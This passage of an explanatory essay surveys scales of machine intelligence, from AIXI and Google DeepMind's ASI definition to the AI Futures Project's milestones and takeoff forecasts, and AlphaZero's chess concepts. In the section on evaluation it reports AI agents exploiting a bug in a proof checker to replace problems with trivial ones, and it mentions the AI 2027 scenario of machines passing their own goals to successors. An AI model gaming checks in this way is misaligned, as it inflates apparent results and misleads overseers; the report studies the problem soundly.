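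No one can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Genewein and colleagues say they do not use it literally. They use it to support the idea that intelligence is a matter of degree, and they suggest giving more weight to tasks of human interest. That would make the measure more relevant, but people would again be deciding which tasks matter more.

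### Universal AI

The top of the scale is Universal AI, the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. Hutter devised its mathematical form, AIXI, before he and Legg turned it into a measure.

AIXI begins by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it raises the probability of the descriptions that predicted the observation and discards those it contradicts. If AIXI has seen the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8, a short program that keeps doubling fits them, and so do countless longer programs that produce the same four numbers and then do something else, but the short one has most of the probability. AIXI then works out which course of action would bring the most reward on average across all the remaining descriptions. It explores only when it expects the knowledge to bring more reward later.

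No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including some that never finish. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power, but with the simplest ones, each small improvement takes much more computing power than the last.

AIXI has the best average performance, but Genewein and colleagues point out that a more specialised system may beat it on any particular set of tests. A program that already knows chess openings would win its first games against an AIXI with no experience of chess. A fair comparison would therefore either set AIXI against a company's whole training procedure, rather than the finished model, or give AIXI the same training data as that model. As the set of tests becomes broader, AIXI eventually outperforms the more specialised system.

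AIXI also cannot reason properly about its own place in the world or about a second agent like itself. It considers only computable environments, and because AIXI is not computable, none of those environments can contain it. Researchers have recently extended the theory to cover these cases.

Universal AI shows that this kind of ranking has a top, which the fictional scales leave open. It shows much less about how foreign a mind is, because the score counts rewards and ignores how an agent gets them. A mind that reasoned much as we do would rank equally with one that nobody could follow if both earned the same rewards.

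### Is the climb smooth?

Progress can be uneven even when the scale that measures it is continuous. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI. All four could operate at once, and some would produce more step-like progress than others.

More computing power, larger models and more data would probably bring the smoothest progress. The report estimates that each year hardware provides 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms triple what can be done with the same computing power. Together, these multiply "effective compute" about elevenfold a year, which the report rounds down to ten. Some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, which can result from how they were tested. If a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 50 per cent of the time completes the task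 about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent it succeeds in about 11 per cent of attempts, and at 98 per cent in about 82 per cent. A test that counts only completed tasks will therefore show almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump.

New kinds of algorithm could produce distinct steps in ability. A designer can make learning much more efficient by building in assumptions about the world, but these assumptions also limit what the system can ever learn, and more computing power will not remove the limit. Further progress then requires a new design. These limits resemble the barriers in Orion's Arm, except that engineers know of at least one way around them in theory. An approximation of AIXI has no such built-in limit and would get past any barrier with enough computing power, though the amount needed might be absurdly large.

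Groups of AIs could skip a tier. If individual systems stopped improving at the human level, companies could still run millions of them, and a well-organised group of a million might outperform any human research field. That group would be an ASI in Google DeepMind's sense, even though no individual machine had reached Chalmers's AI+ level. Nobody knows whether a million copies of one model would benefit from working together as much as a million different people do.

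The last route is recursive improvement, in which AI helps to develop better AI. The report divides it into three kinds by analogy with human history. AIs can rewrite their own code, much as evolution changes genes. They can build up proofs, tools and other records for later AIs to learn from, as human culture does. They can also specialise, which frees resources for more specialists. Human genes change slowly, so people have advanced mainly by the second and third methods, but an AI's code is easy to change. Any of the three kinds of improvement could speed up or gradually stop, and continuous progress could be fast enough to look like a sudden jump.

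### The abstraction barrier

Several of the obstacles in the report would slow progress without dividing it into tiers. Developers may run out of good training text, money, chips or electricity. Governments may slow development deliberately. Research may also become harder, as Thorstad argued. The authors reply that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, the number of artificial researchers would multiply eighteenfold, the increase that chip research needed, in a little over a year, but this accounts only for the thinking that research requires and not for the experiments.

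The "abstraction barrier" is different because it would be a real dividing line between minds. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author, suggests that AI systems trained on human writing may be able to recombine human concepts but not form fundamentally new ones. The report asks readers to imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only what people knew before Newton in that text. According to the report, such a model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

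The claim about the model is probably right, but the example does not show that a barrier to inventing new concepts is the reason. Nobody before Newton could have worked out relativity just by reasoning from the books in a library either. It took people two more centuries of experiments and arguments, so a fair test would let the model do experiments and write down its results. If it still invented no new concepts after the equivalent of two centuries, that would be good evidence of a barrier.

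The report also discusses creativity, which the philosopher Margaret Boden divided into three kinds: combining familiar ideas in new ways, exploring an existing way of thinking, and creating a new way of thinking. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised experts, but it was a discovery within an existing game. The report places AI's achievements so far, including its proofs of new theorems, mainly in the first two groups, and says the third may be a hallmark of ASI. The report declines to draw finer tiers, but this suggests one dividing line that doesn't depend on how many experts a machine can beat.

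A vast group of AI systems could count as an ASI on one test and not on the other. If the abstraction barrier holds for individual systems, the group might still outperform human experts on nearly every task, because most tasks need no new fundamental concepts. New concepts would also have to be checked against the physical world, so the speed of experiments might limit progress beyond the barrier, however fast the machines could think.

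### Reading the scale above human level

Even if progress is smooth, people may be unable to tell how capable a machine has become. Once it beats every expert, comparing it with experts can't show any further improvement. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and regard it as unsolved.

One solution is to let machines compete with each other, which is how programmers rate chess programs that no human can beat. The results rank the machines and even show how far apart they are, but only at that game. Another solution is to have one AI set problems for others to solve, but a capable system may find a flaw in the test before it finds the answer. In one experiment that the report describes, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied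 the trick, although some objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Anyone who looked only at the number of accepted proofs would have thought the agents had suddenly become much better at mathematics.

### What no superintelligence could do

Genewein and colleagues stress that an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. They list six kinds of limit, which would apply at every level.

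| Kind of limit | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Physics | Sending signals faster than light, or erasing information without using energy |
| Real time | Speeding up a process in the world that nobody can simulate accurately, such as the growth of an animal |
| Handling matter | Building things instantly, or making every arrangement of matter that one can describe |
| Knowledge | Predicting exactly from incomplete or imprecise measurements |
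| Computational difficulty | Finding exact solutions to some problems that need too many steps |
| Logic | Deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop |

These limits are firm, but many are a long way off. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine running on 20 watts, like a human brain, could therefore erase up to about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

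We can also infer little about particular achievements from the limits, as the authors emphasise. As far as anyone knows, an ASI could not play provably perfect chess, because that would require searching a hopelessly large number of positions. But programs already play far better than any person without playing perfectly. To show that an ASI could never cure ageing, we would have to prove that even a good approximate solution is out of reach, and theorists can rarely prove such things. Sometimes the only way to find out how good an approximation can be is to look for one.

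### A scale with numerical gates

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes levels meant to be testable. It borrows the idea of a short numbered series from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they use. The scale starts at AAI-0, software that follows a fixed script. AAI-4 is full AGI, and AAI-5 is superintelligence, which Chojecki describes as better than people at any task.

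A system receives a score between 0 and 1 on each of ten axes, including planning, memory, tool use and control of a body. To reach a level, it must pass numerical thresholds, called gates. It must also show that it can extend its own abilities and keep itself working when its surroundings change.

Chojecki combines the ten scores with a geometric mean, which penalises unevenness. If all axes have the same weight, a system with nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.82 but a geometric mean of 0.72. Chojecki is also careful to credit self-improvement only for gains beyond those of an unrevised copy. If an AI revises itself and its test score rises from 60 to 70, while an unrevised copy's score rises from 60 to 63 over the same period, the revision gets credit for seven points.

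Each axis has a lower and an upper reference point, and the upper one may be the performance of a team of experts. A system at or above that point scores 1. If the reference points are 20 and 80, a raw result of 50 becomes 0.5, but results of 80 and 8,000 both become 1. The axes therefore measure differences up to the expert level but not beyond it, much like the percentiles in *Levels of AGI*.

Chojecki tries to reach higher levels by measuring improvement over time. His self-improvement coefficient is how much a system's capability grows for each unit of resources the system itself decides to use. He proves that, under certain conditions, an AAI-3 system that improves fast enough will eventually become AAI-5. As with Chalmers's induction, the hard question is whether real machines would meet the conditions for long enough. That can't be settled by a theorem, but developers could measure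 the coefficient for successive systems and see whether it was falling.

### Scoring the definitions themselves

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ranks definitions of AGI by how well they would settle a public dispute about whether a machine had reached it. He rates *Levels of AGI* high for making breadth part of the definition and stating clearly what role autonomy plays. He gives it only the middle rating, "partial", on three other criteria, because it describes what a future set of tests should be like but does not supply one, its human comparison group needs more detail, and it has no fixed procedure for changing the levels.

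These ratings are one person's judgement, and no independent raters have checked them yet. But his main example shows why the choice of definition matters. He considers the claim that AI systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many tasks. A definition based only on performance could support this claim if everyone accepted the choice of tasks, but *Levels of AGI* put the same kind of system at "Emerging", its lowest level for AI.

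Google DeepMind's definition of ASI specifies the comparison group in much more detail than most definitions, and the fixed year keeps the standard stable. But it would probably rate poorly on whether competent judges could agree on a result, because the group of experts is imaginary.

Aguilera Briones also asks who wrote each definition, who benefits from the verdict and who may change the rules. The choice of tests for *Levels of AGI* and any later revision remain linked to Google DeepMind, which wrote the scale and builds some of the systems on it. He does not take this as evidence of bias, but the link matters more for ASI than for ordinary products. If a government or a contract made something depend on a machine reaching ASI, the people best placed to judge whether it had might be those who built it.

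## The AI Futures Project's milestones and the speed between them

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has placed several milestones between the ability of a median person and that of a whole field of experts, a wide range that Google DeepMind left undivided. The group tries to estimate how long AI will take to get from each milestone to the next.

The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a story it published in April 2025. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own programming in March 2027, and its machines improve themselves until they reach superintelligence in December. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said on a podcast, AXRP's *50* (2026), that a separate takeoff forecast influenced how far apart the milestones were in the story. But he said the forecast mostly explained reasoning the writers had already done, because changing the story's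 pace would have meant a lot of rewriting.

### Five milestones

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, uses these milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | How the model makes this more exact |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Replace an AI company's programmers | With 5% of the company's computing power, it gets as much coding done as the human programmers would without AI |
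| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Replace the company's researchers as well | It judges research as well as the staff would if each were as skilled as the best of them |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Far surpass the best researcher | It is twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above the median one |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
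| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Far surpass the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional |

The first three milestones concern AI research, and the last two concern general ability. The model calculates progress in research and then converts it into general ability, which the group admits is very rough. All the comparisons are with individual skill, so a machine could be an ASI on this scale without meeting Google DeepMind's higher bar of beating tens of thousands of experts working together.

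Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog found some of the milestone definitions vague. The blog describes an automated coder as one that an AI company would keep even if that meant laying off all its software engineers. One reader objected that no company faces that choice, and that there is a wide range between a company that would collapse without its engineers and one that has already let them go. One of the forecasters agreed this was a weakness but said the alternatives they had considered seemed worse. Another reader complained that "virtually all" tasks means nothing without a number, and compared it to predicting when spaceships will "almost" reach the speed of light. The model uses a threshold of 95 per cent, though a threshold of 99 per cent might put the milestone years later.

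None of the milestones measures how foreign a mind is. The machines in *AI 2027* do develop more foreign goals as they advance, and each generation builds the next to share its own goals rather than people's. But the writers had to guess what those goals would be. They chose an outcome in which the machines come to value, as ends in themselves, things that are useful for almost any goal. Lifland recalled giving that outcome a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

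### Twice as far above the best

The AI Futures Project's rule for the superintelligent researcher and for ASI resembles Chalmers's threshold for AI++, but uses a median professional instead of a mouse. Both require a unit for measuring the distance between minds, and the project has used two such units.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanied *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) measured the gaps between researchers in doublings of the value of their work. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, the gap is two doublings. A superintelligent researcher must be twice as far above the best, or four doublings, which makes its work 16 times as valuable as the best researcher's. Measuring the gap by subtraction would set a much lower threshold. If the median researcher's work is worth one unit, the best researcher's is worth four, a gap of three. The superintelligent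 researcher's work would then have to be worth six units more than the best researcher's, or ten units, which is only two and a half times as much.

The December model expresses ability in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely a population is spread. To place a machine, we imagine an endless supply of researchers produced by the same process as the company's staff, for example on parallel Earths, and work out how rare someone of the machine's ability would be among them. A researcher who is one in 1,000 is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. A superintelligent researcher would have to be about 9.3 above it, a level that roughly one person in a hundred billion billion would reach. This threshold depends on how many researchers the company has, so hiring could change it. If the company had only 100 researchers and its best was one in 100, a superintelligent researcher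 would have to be about one in 670 billion.

For ASI, the group avoids this problem by defining the "median professional" as the median person if everyone who took the SAT, the American university entrance test, had trained for the job. The threshold then doesn't depend on how many people enter a profession, but the reference point is hypothetical.

### The rule applied to chess

Chess has an established rating system, so it makes a good test of the rule. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player, is rated about 2,840. The strongest programs are rated about 3,650 on lists compiled from games between programs. The two sets of ratings are only roughly comparable, because top programs seldom play people. The other ratings in the table are round figures, and the middle one is a guess.

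| Whom we take as the median | Rating | Carlsen's lead | ASI line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A median grandmaster | 2,500 | 340 | 3,520 |
| A median SAT-taker with professional training | 2,000 | 840 | 4,520 |
| A median club player | 1,600 | 1,240 | 5,320 |

Today's best program is already superintelligent at chess if we compare Carlsen with other grandmasters, but 1,670 rating points short if we compare him with club players. Grandmasters are the better match for "professional", but only people who are already exceptional become grandmasters, which is why the group imagines training everyone in its definition.

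The highest line may be impossible to reach. A player 1,670 rating points above today's best program would have to score about 15,000 game points against it for every one it gave up. If a perfect player won 99 out of 100 games against the program and drew the other, it would be rated only about 920 points higher, at 4,570. In any field where the best people are fairly close to perfection, no machine could meet the group's definition of ASI, however intelligent it was.

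### Turning tiers into dates

For each step between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how many years human researchers would need without AI help or extra computing power. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work, expressed as a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 25 means that one week of research with AI achieves as much as 25 weeks without it. The multiplier covers only software improvements, which account for about half of current AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power.

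Their 2025 scale started with a "superhuman coder", a more demanding milestone than the later automated coder. The company must be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has human researchers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the best human programmer. Kokotajlo and Lifland assigned multipliers of 5 to the superhuman coder, 25 to the superhuman researcher, 250 to the superintelligent researcher and 2,000 to ASI.

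| Step | Human-only time | Divided by the multiplier at the start | Divided by the multiplier at the end | Median in their simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 10 months | 2 months | About 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 9 months | 4 weeks | About 4 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to ASI | 95 years | 5 months | 2½ weeks | About 2 months |

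(They also gave a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, in which case the first step would take no time.)

The simulated times fall between the results of the two divisions because the machines improve along the way. The multiplier rises from 25 to 250 between a superhuman and a superintelligent researcher, so the first half of the work takes about three quarters of the time. The last step is the hardest for humans but takes the least calendar time. The median time from superhuman coder to ASI is about a year.

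The range around that median is enormous. For the last step, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 per cent interval for human-only time runs from 2.4 years to 1,000,000 years. If we shorten both ends in the same proportion as the median, we get a day and a half and about 1,700 years. Their own simulation gave an interval from about four days to more than a century. They thought the upper end was probably too high, but noted that software progress might slow dramatically if nobody added computing power. If a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, their interval for the date of ASI would run from June 2027 to after 2100.

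A few professional forecasters at FutureSearch also estimated the first two steps. They expected the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher to take a year, about three times Kokotajlo and Lifland's median.

### Where the 19 and 95 years come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate the long human-only times by assuming that each doubling of all the research ever done on AI software multiplies the value of an AI researcher's work by a fixed amount. They put the total at about 10 years' worth of research when AI matches the company's median researcher, and suppose that 5 more years of human work, which would multiply the total by 1.5, would produce a superhuman AI researcher.

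By the gap rule, a superintelligent researcher is two such steps further on, so the total must grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 to about 34, which takes 19 years. Getting from there to ASI takes an estimated one and a half jumps, each as large as the one from superhuman to superintelligent researcher. That takes about 80 years using the central values, and the median is 95 years when the simulation includes the uncertainty.

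If we change the 5 years to 10, the 19 years become 60 and the 80 become 560. The estimate of one and a half jumps is very uncertain, with an 80 per cent interval from 0.3 to 7.5. Each extra jump multiplies the research needed, so modest disagreements about the early steps can become disagreements of centuries about the last one.

The calculation also assumes that people working alone would eventually reach ASI. Lem's Golem would disagree, because it thought only a mind already at a higher level could work out how to reach that level. Kokotajlo and Lifland have some sympathy with the idea that extra time is not always enough. They remark that Carlsen would never match the top chess programs even if he studied for billions of years. They also accept that if AI makes discoveries human civilisation could never have made, its progress multiplier in that field is infinite. As with the S1 minds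 in Orion's Arm, a finite multiplier is then only a rough average over tasks that people could also do.

### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods of estimating the superhuman researcher's multiplier. Multiplying together the gains from all the ways such a machine might help gave 417, which they thought too high. They preferred the other two methods, which gave 26 and 24.

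To get 26, Kokotajlo and Lifland first imagine that everyone in the company works 30 times faster. Each person would then have only a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought, which would cut the gain to about sevenfold, according to informal polls. Having thirty times as many workers would multiply the gain by 3, and raising everyone to the level of the best researcher would multiply it by another 2.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland then reduce the result because the machines would mostly be copies of one another and might share blind spots.

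The higher multipliers depend on what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking good experiments and learning from the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best person instead of its median one. The median answers were about sixfold overall and 3.25-fold from research taste alone. A superintelligent researcher is two such gaps above the best person, so they squared 3.25, got roughly 10 and raised the multiplier from 25 to 250. If the answer had been 2, the multiplier would have risen fourfold, to 100. They then multiplied 250 by 8, also a rough estimate, to get 2,000 for ASI.

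Much therefore depends on whether researchers' taste can keep improving far beyond the human range at the same rate as within it. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that ability among researchers shows no sign of levelling off near the top, and that it would be a coincidence if the best person alive were exactly at the limit. That is a fair reason to expect some room above us, but it does not establish whether the best possible taste is 3 times better than ours or 1,000 times better, the low end of their expected range.

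### The objection from bottlenecks

*AI 2027* soon met an objection based on Amdahl's law, the rule behind the earlier example of a program that engineers can only partly speed up. Under that law, work can't become 2,000 times faster if even a thousandth of it stays at human speed.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies this to AI research, which includes running experiments, cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety. Some of these tasks will probably be harder to automate than others. The post also points out that the forecast relies on a series of guesses, each depending on the one before, so we should have less confidence in the final date than in any single step.

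Kokotajlo and Lifland had already given part of an answer. They argued that if AI picks experiments that are five times as informative, the same amount of experimental work produces five times as much progress. The gain can then exceed the factor of two that Amdahl's law seems to impose when half of researchers' time goes into running experiments and AI does not speed that up. The post replied that progress in AI is not simply the product of two factors, and that better choices will not compensate for every bottleneck.

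The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a stronger answer, based on the milestones' definitions. A superhuman researcher has to outperform people at whatever task would otherwise hold up the work. If AI is still poor at designing tests, and this slows research down, the company does not yet have a superhuman researcher. The critic accepted this in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone.

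But the same definition makes the milestones harder to reach. Greenblatt thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to match the best human experts at basically everything except vision. Companies would have to build the first such AI without one to help them, and the critic thought this might take longer than Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed. Greenblatt's answer therefore supports the multipliers but may delay when they apply.

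Limits on computing power are a separate problem, since even a perfect researcher has to wait for experiments to run. One commenter imagined an AI company with only 300 researchers, all mediocre and 100 times slower than normal. It would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI with the same computers, so a company with far more, far better and far faster researchers should make much faster progress. The comparison is helpful, but the slow company's computers would stand idle while its researchers thought, whereas the fast company's researchers would be waiting for the computers and would gain less and less from extra speed. Better research taste would still help, because it gets more out of each experiment.

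### Research taste and runs that fizzle

The December 2025 model no longer uses human-only years. It tracks two skills, coding and research taste, and the supply of computing power for experiments. In the model, automated coding speeds up research at first but soon matters less, because the company runs short of computing power to test its ideas. After that, research accelerates mainly because taste improves.

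The model replaces Chalmers's proportionality thesis with a comparison between how quickly taste improves and how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Better taste leads to better AI, which has better taste in turn. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, which the group calls a taste-only singularity.

In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, ten doublings take a little over three years. In the median case of the new model, with taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last, so ten doublings take about 26 years if the first again takes a year. The median depends on uncertain estimates, and the doublings speed up in 38 per cent of the model's runs. In 17 per cent of runs, they speed up at least as sharply as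 in *AI 2027*.

Some runs therefore fizzle before they reach ASI. The machines can do all the research, but their taste improves too slowly to make up for the growing difficulty of the problems, so further progress has to wait for more computing power. The model lets the supply of computers grow, so a fizzle is temporary, unlike the barriers in Orion's Arm, which no amount of hardware can overcome.

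Lifland's version of the model gives a 26 per cent chance of going from automated coder to ASI in less than a year, and a 43 per cent chance of doing so in less than three. He raised these to 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. That leaves a 40 per cent chance that the transition takes three years or more, or never happens.

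Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, expects a faster takeoff because he thinks AI's research taste will improve more quickly. In a 2026 exchange on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland reported setting the parameter for this improvement at 2.1, compared with Kokotajlo's 3.0. Using the lower value in Kokotajlo's version of the model increased the time between automated coder and ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years. Both forecasters used the same milestones and nearly all the same equations, so most of their disagreement about takeoff comes from this parameter, which researchers have only begun to measure.

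### Dates that keep moving

Critics have also questioned the date of the first milestone. The group's main evidence for it came from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the coding tasks AI can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes skilled people. This "time horizon" had been doubling every few months. The *AI 2027* model gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date.

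A computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym reviewed the code and found little to justify the curve. The physicist showed that two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, could fit the record closely, though one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months. The simulations also started from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's measurement had a wide margin of error. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and changed the published explanation, but still disagreed about the method.

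The forecasters justify their curve by arguing that if AI will one day outperform people at coding tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at some point. That is true on their interpretation of the measure, but it doesn't show when this will happen or what the curve will look like beforehand. In December 2025 Kokotajlo calculated that switching to a steady exponential, with his other estimates unchanged, would delay the automated coder by five years, to 2034.

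The group itself found other faults. The old model did not account for software research getting harder as it advances, and a programming error exaggerated how much AI would help before the first milestone. With these corrections and other changes, the new model's estimate for full automation of coding was roughly three to five years later than the old one's.

Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed much of the delay. Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Newer models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, and Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one because of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

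In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more ways to estimate the date: the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which is encouraging, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three and admit they may have been biased towards confirming their existing views. They also judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75 per cent, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

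The August update also made two changes that moved the takeoff estimates in opposite directions. In the model, a company must now train a new system before it can benefit from a software improvement, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. But Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly research taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3, after seeing early results from a test by P-Zero Research. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as human experts on the tasks in that test whose answers researchers could check. If the result holds for less clear-cut questions, AI may be closer to good researchers than its need for human direction suggests.

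All these dates now assume that companies develop AI as fast as technology allows. If a government limited AI development, or a company paused its own, every milestone could be delayed without making the forecast wrong.

### The speed-up so far

The multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000 describe machines that nobody has built, so evidence from 2026 can test only the start of the forecast. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make software progress 50% faster in early 2026 and five times as fast when the superhuman coder arrived.

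Estimates of the speed-up in coding alone differ widely. The August update cites a METR study that measured a gain of between 4 and 20 per cent. METR thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about fourfold. Kokotajlo settled on twofold. People's estimates of their own gains are unreliable, since METR had earlier found that programmers overestimated how much AI was helping them.

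Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor. If coding takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it four times faster, the team speeds up by a factor of only 1.6. In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI. Its coding could still have sped up a lot, but its research speedup is well below even the multiplier of 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland assigned to a superhuman coder.

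A low multiplier today does not rule out a high one soon, because the gain may be growing exponentially. In a simplified version of the August model, Kokotajlo assumes that the part of the coding speed-up above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would need a 20-fold speed-up. The starting value then makes a large difference:

| Coding speed-up in August 2026 | Doublings needed to reach 20-fold | Date of the automated coder |
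|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (Anthropic's staff) | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| 2-fold (Kokotajlo) | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 1.04-fold (the low end of METR's study) | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |

If we subtract 1 from each of these starting values, the largest is about seventy-five times the smallest, yet the dates are less than three years apart. With the same starting value but a doubling time of ten months instead of five, Kokotajlo's date would move to early 2030. Repeated measurements by the same method would therefore be more useful than one very accurate measurement, even if the method were somewhat biased.

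The same approach could eventually test the steps above the automated coder. Companies could record how much research they complete with a fixed amount of computing power, and whether each generation of AI raises that amount by more than the previous one did. Kokotajlo expected little evidence of this kind within a year of the December model, and thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than better estimates of the model's numbers.

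## AlphaZero's chess concepts: can a weaker mind understand a stronger one?

The AI Futures Project ranks machines by the work they can do, whether or not anyone understands how they do it. Other scales, including Tim Urban's staircase and the fictional barriers in *Golem XIV* and Orion's Arm, add the assumption that a lower mind cannot understand a higher one. Chess offers a partial test of this assumption, because the best programs are far stronger than any person.

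A mind can be opaque in several ways, and people who call higher minds incomprehensible often don't specify which they mean.

| What a weaker mind might do | In chess | With a new mathematical proof |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a stronger mind's actions | Name its next move | Guess the steps of the proof |
| Predict outcomes | Expect it to win | Expect it to prove the theorem |
| Check its results | See that the king is in checkmate | Run the proof through a proof checker |
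| Understand its reasons | Explain why a strange move works | Explain why the theorem is true |

A weaker mind may have some of these abilities without the others. A beginner can confirm a checkmate without having foreseen the moves that led to it. Hardly anyone could have predicted the steps of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but specialists understood them once he wrote them down.

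### Predicting the winner but not the moves

As a mind becomes more capable, we grow less sure what it will do but more sure that it will get what it wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this "Vingean uncertainty", after Vernor Vinge.

Suppose Ben, a club player, plays a top chess program. He can't always predict its next move, because if he could, he could play those moves himself and be as strong as the program, and he is much weaker. Yet he can be almost certain that he will lose. At the ratings given earlier, even Carlsen should score only about 1 per cent of the points against the strongest programs.

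The argument shows only that Ben can't predict every move. Many moves, such as recapturing a piece, are easy to guess. Even if he had a 90 per cent chance of guessing each move, he would have only a 1.5 per cent chance of guessing forty in a row, and the few he missed might decide the game.

Ben's confidence about the result also depends on knowing the program's goal. If someone might have set it to lose on purpose, Ben could not predict the winner from its strength alone. And the goal has to be achievable. If success depends on slow experiments, we could be sure of a mind's ability but unsure when it would succeed.

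Vingean uncertainty means that Ben cannot predict the program's moves in advance. He might still understand the winning moves afterwards, particularly if the program helped him, so Vingean uncertainty does not support the claim that higher minds are incomprehensible.

### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers could recover many standard human chess concepts from its neural network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the same network for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to champions.

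The network turns each chess position into thousands of numbers. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the position shows the concept. The method assumes that concepts combine by simple addition, so it may miss any that don't.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many continuations and preferring one. The researchers looked for weights that gave the preferred continuation a higher score than the rejected ones at every step, or a lower score if the plan was to avoid something. Many sets of weights would do this, so they chose the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero. Suppose a position in the preferred continuation has the numbers 2, 5 and 1, and its counterpart in a rejected continuation has 4, 3 and 1. The second number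 is enough to separate them, so the concept needs no weight on the other two.

To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, researchers used positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. With that gap, the stronger version should take about 61 per cent of the points against the weaker.

Most of the candidates were useless, and two filters removed them. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. As the student, the researchers used an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. A concept passed if this training helped, and helped much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

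The second filter tested whether the concept was new to people. The researchers fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games into the network and counted the independent patterns in its responses. One late layer showed 8,269 patterns for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. A concept passed if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always reproduced it more accurately than those from the grandmasters' games. This filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, so about 17 in every 1,000 of the original candidates passed both filters.

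Neither filter is perfect. Grandmasters may know an idea but seldom get a chance to use it, which would make it look newer than it is. The teaching filter also makes the experiment easier for people. Many of the discarded candidates were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, but some may have been too intricate for the student to learn. Someone who believes that weaker minds can't understand stronger ones would most want to test those on people.

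### Teaching the champions

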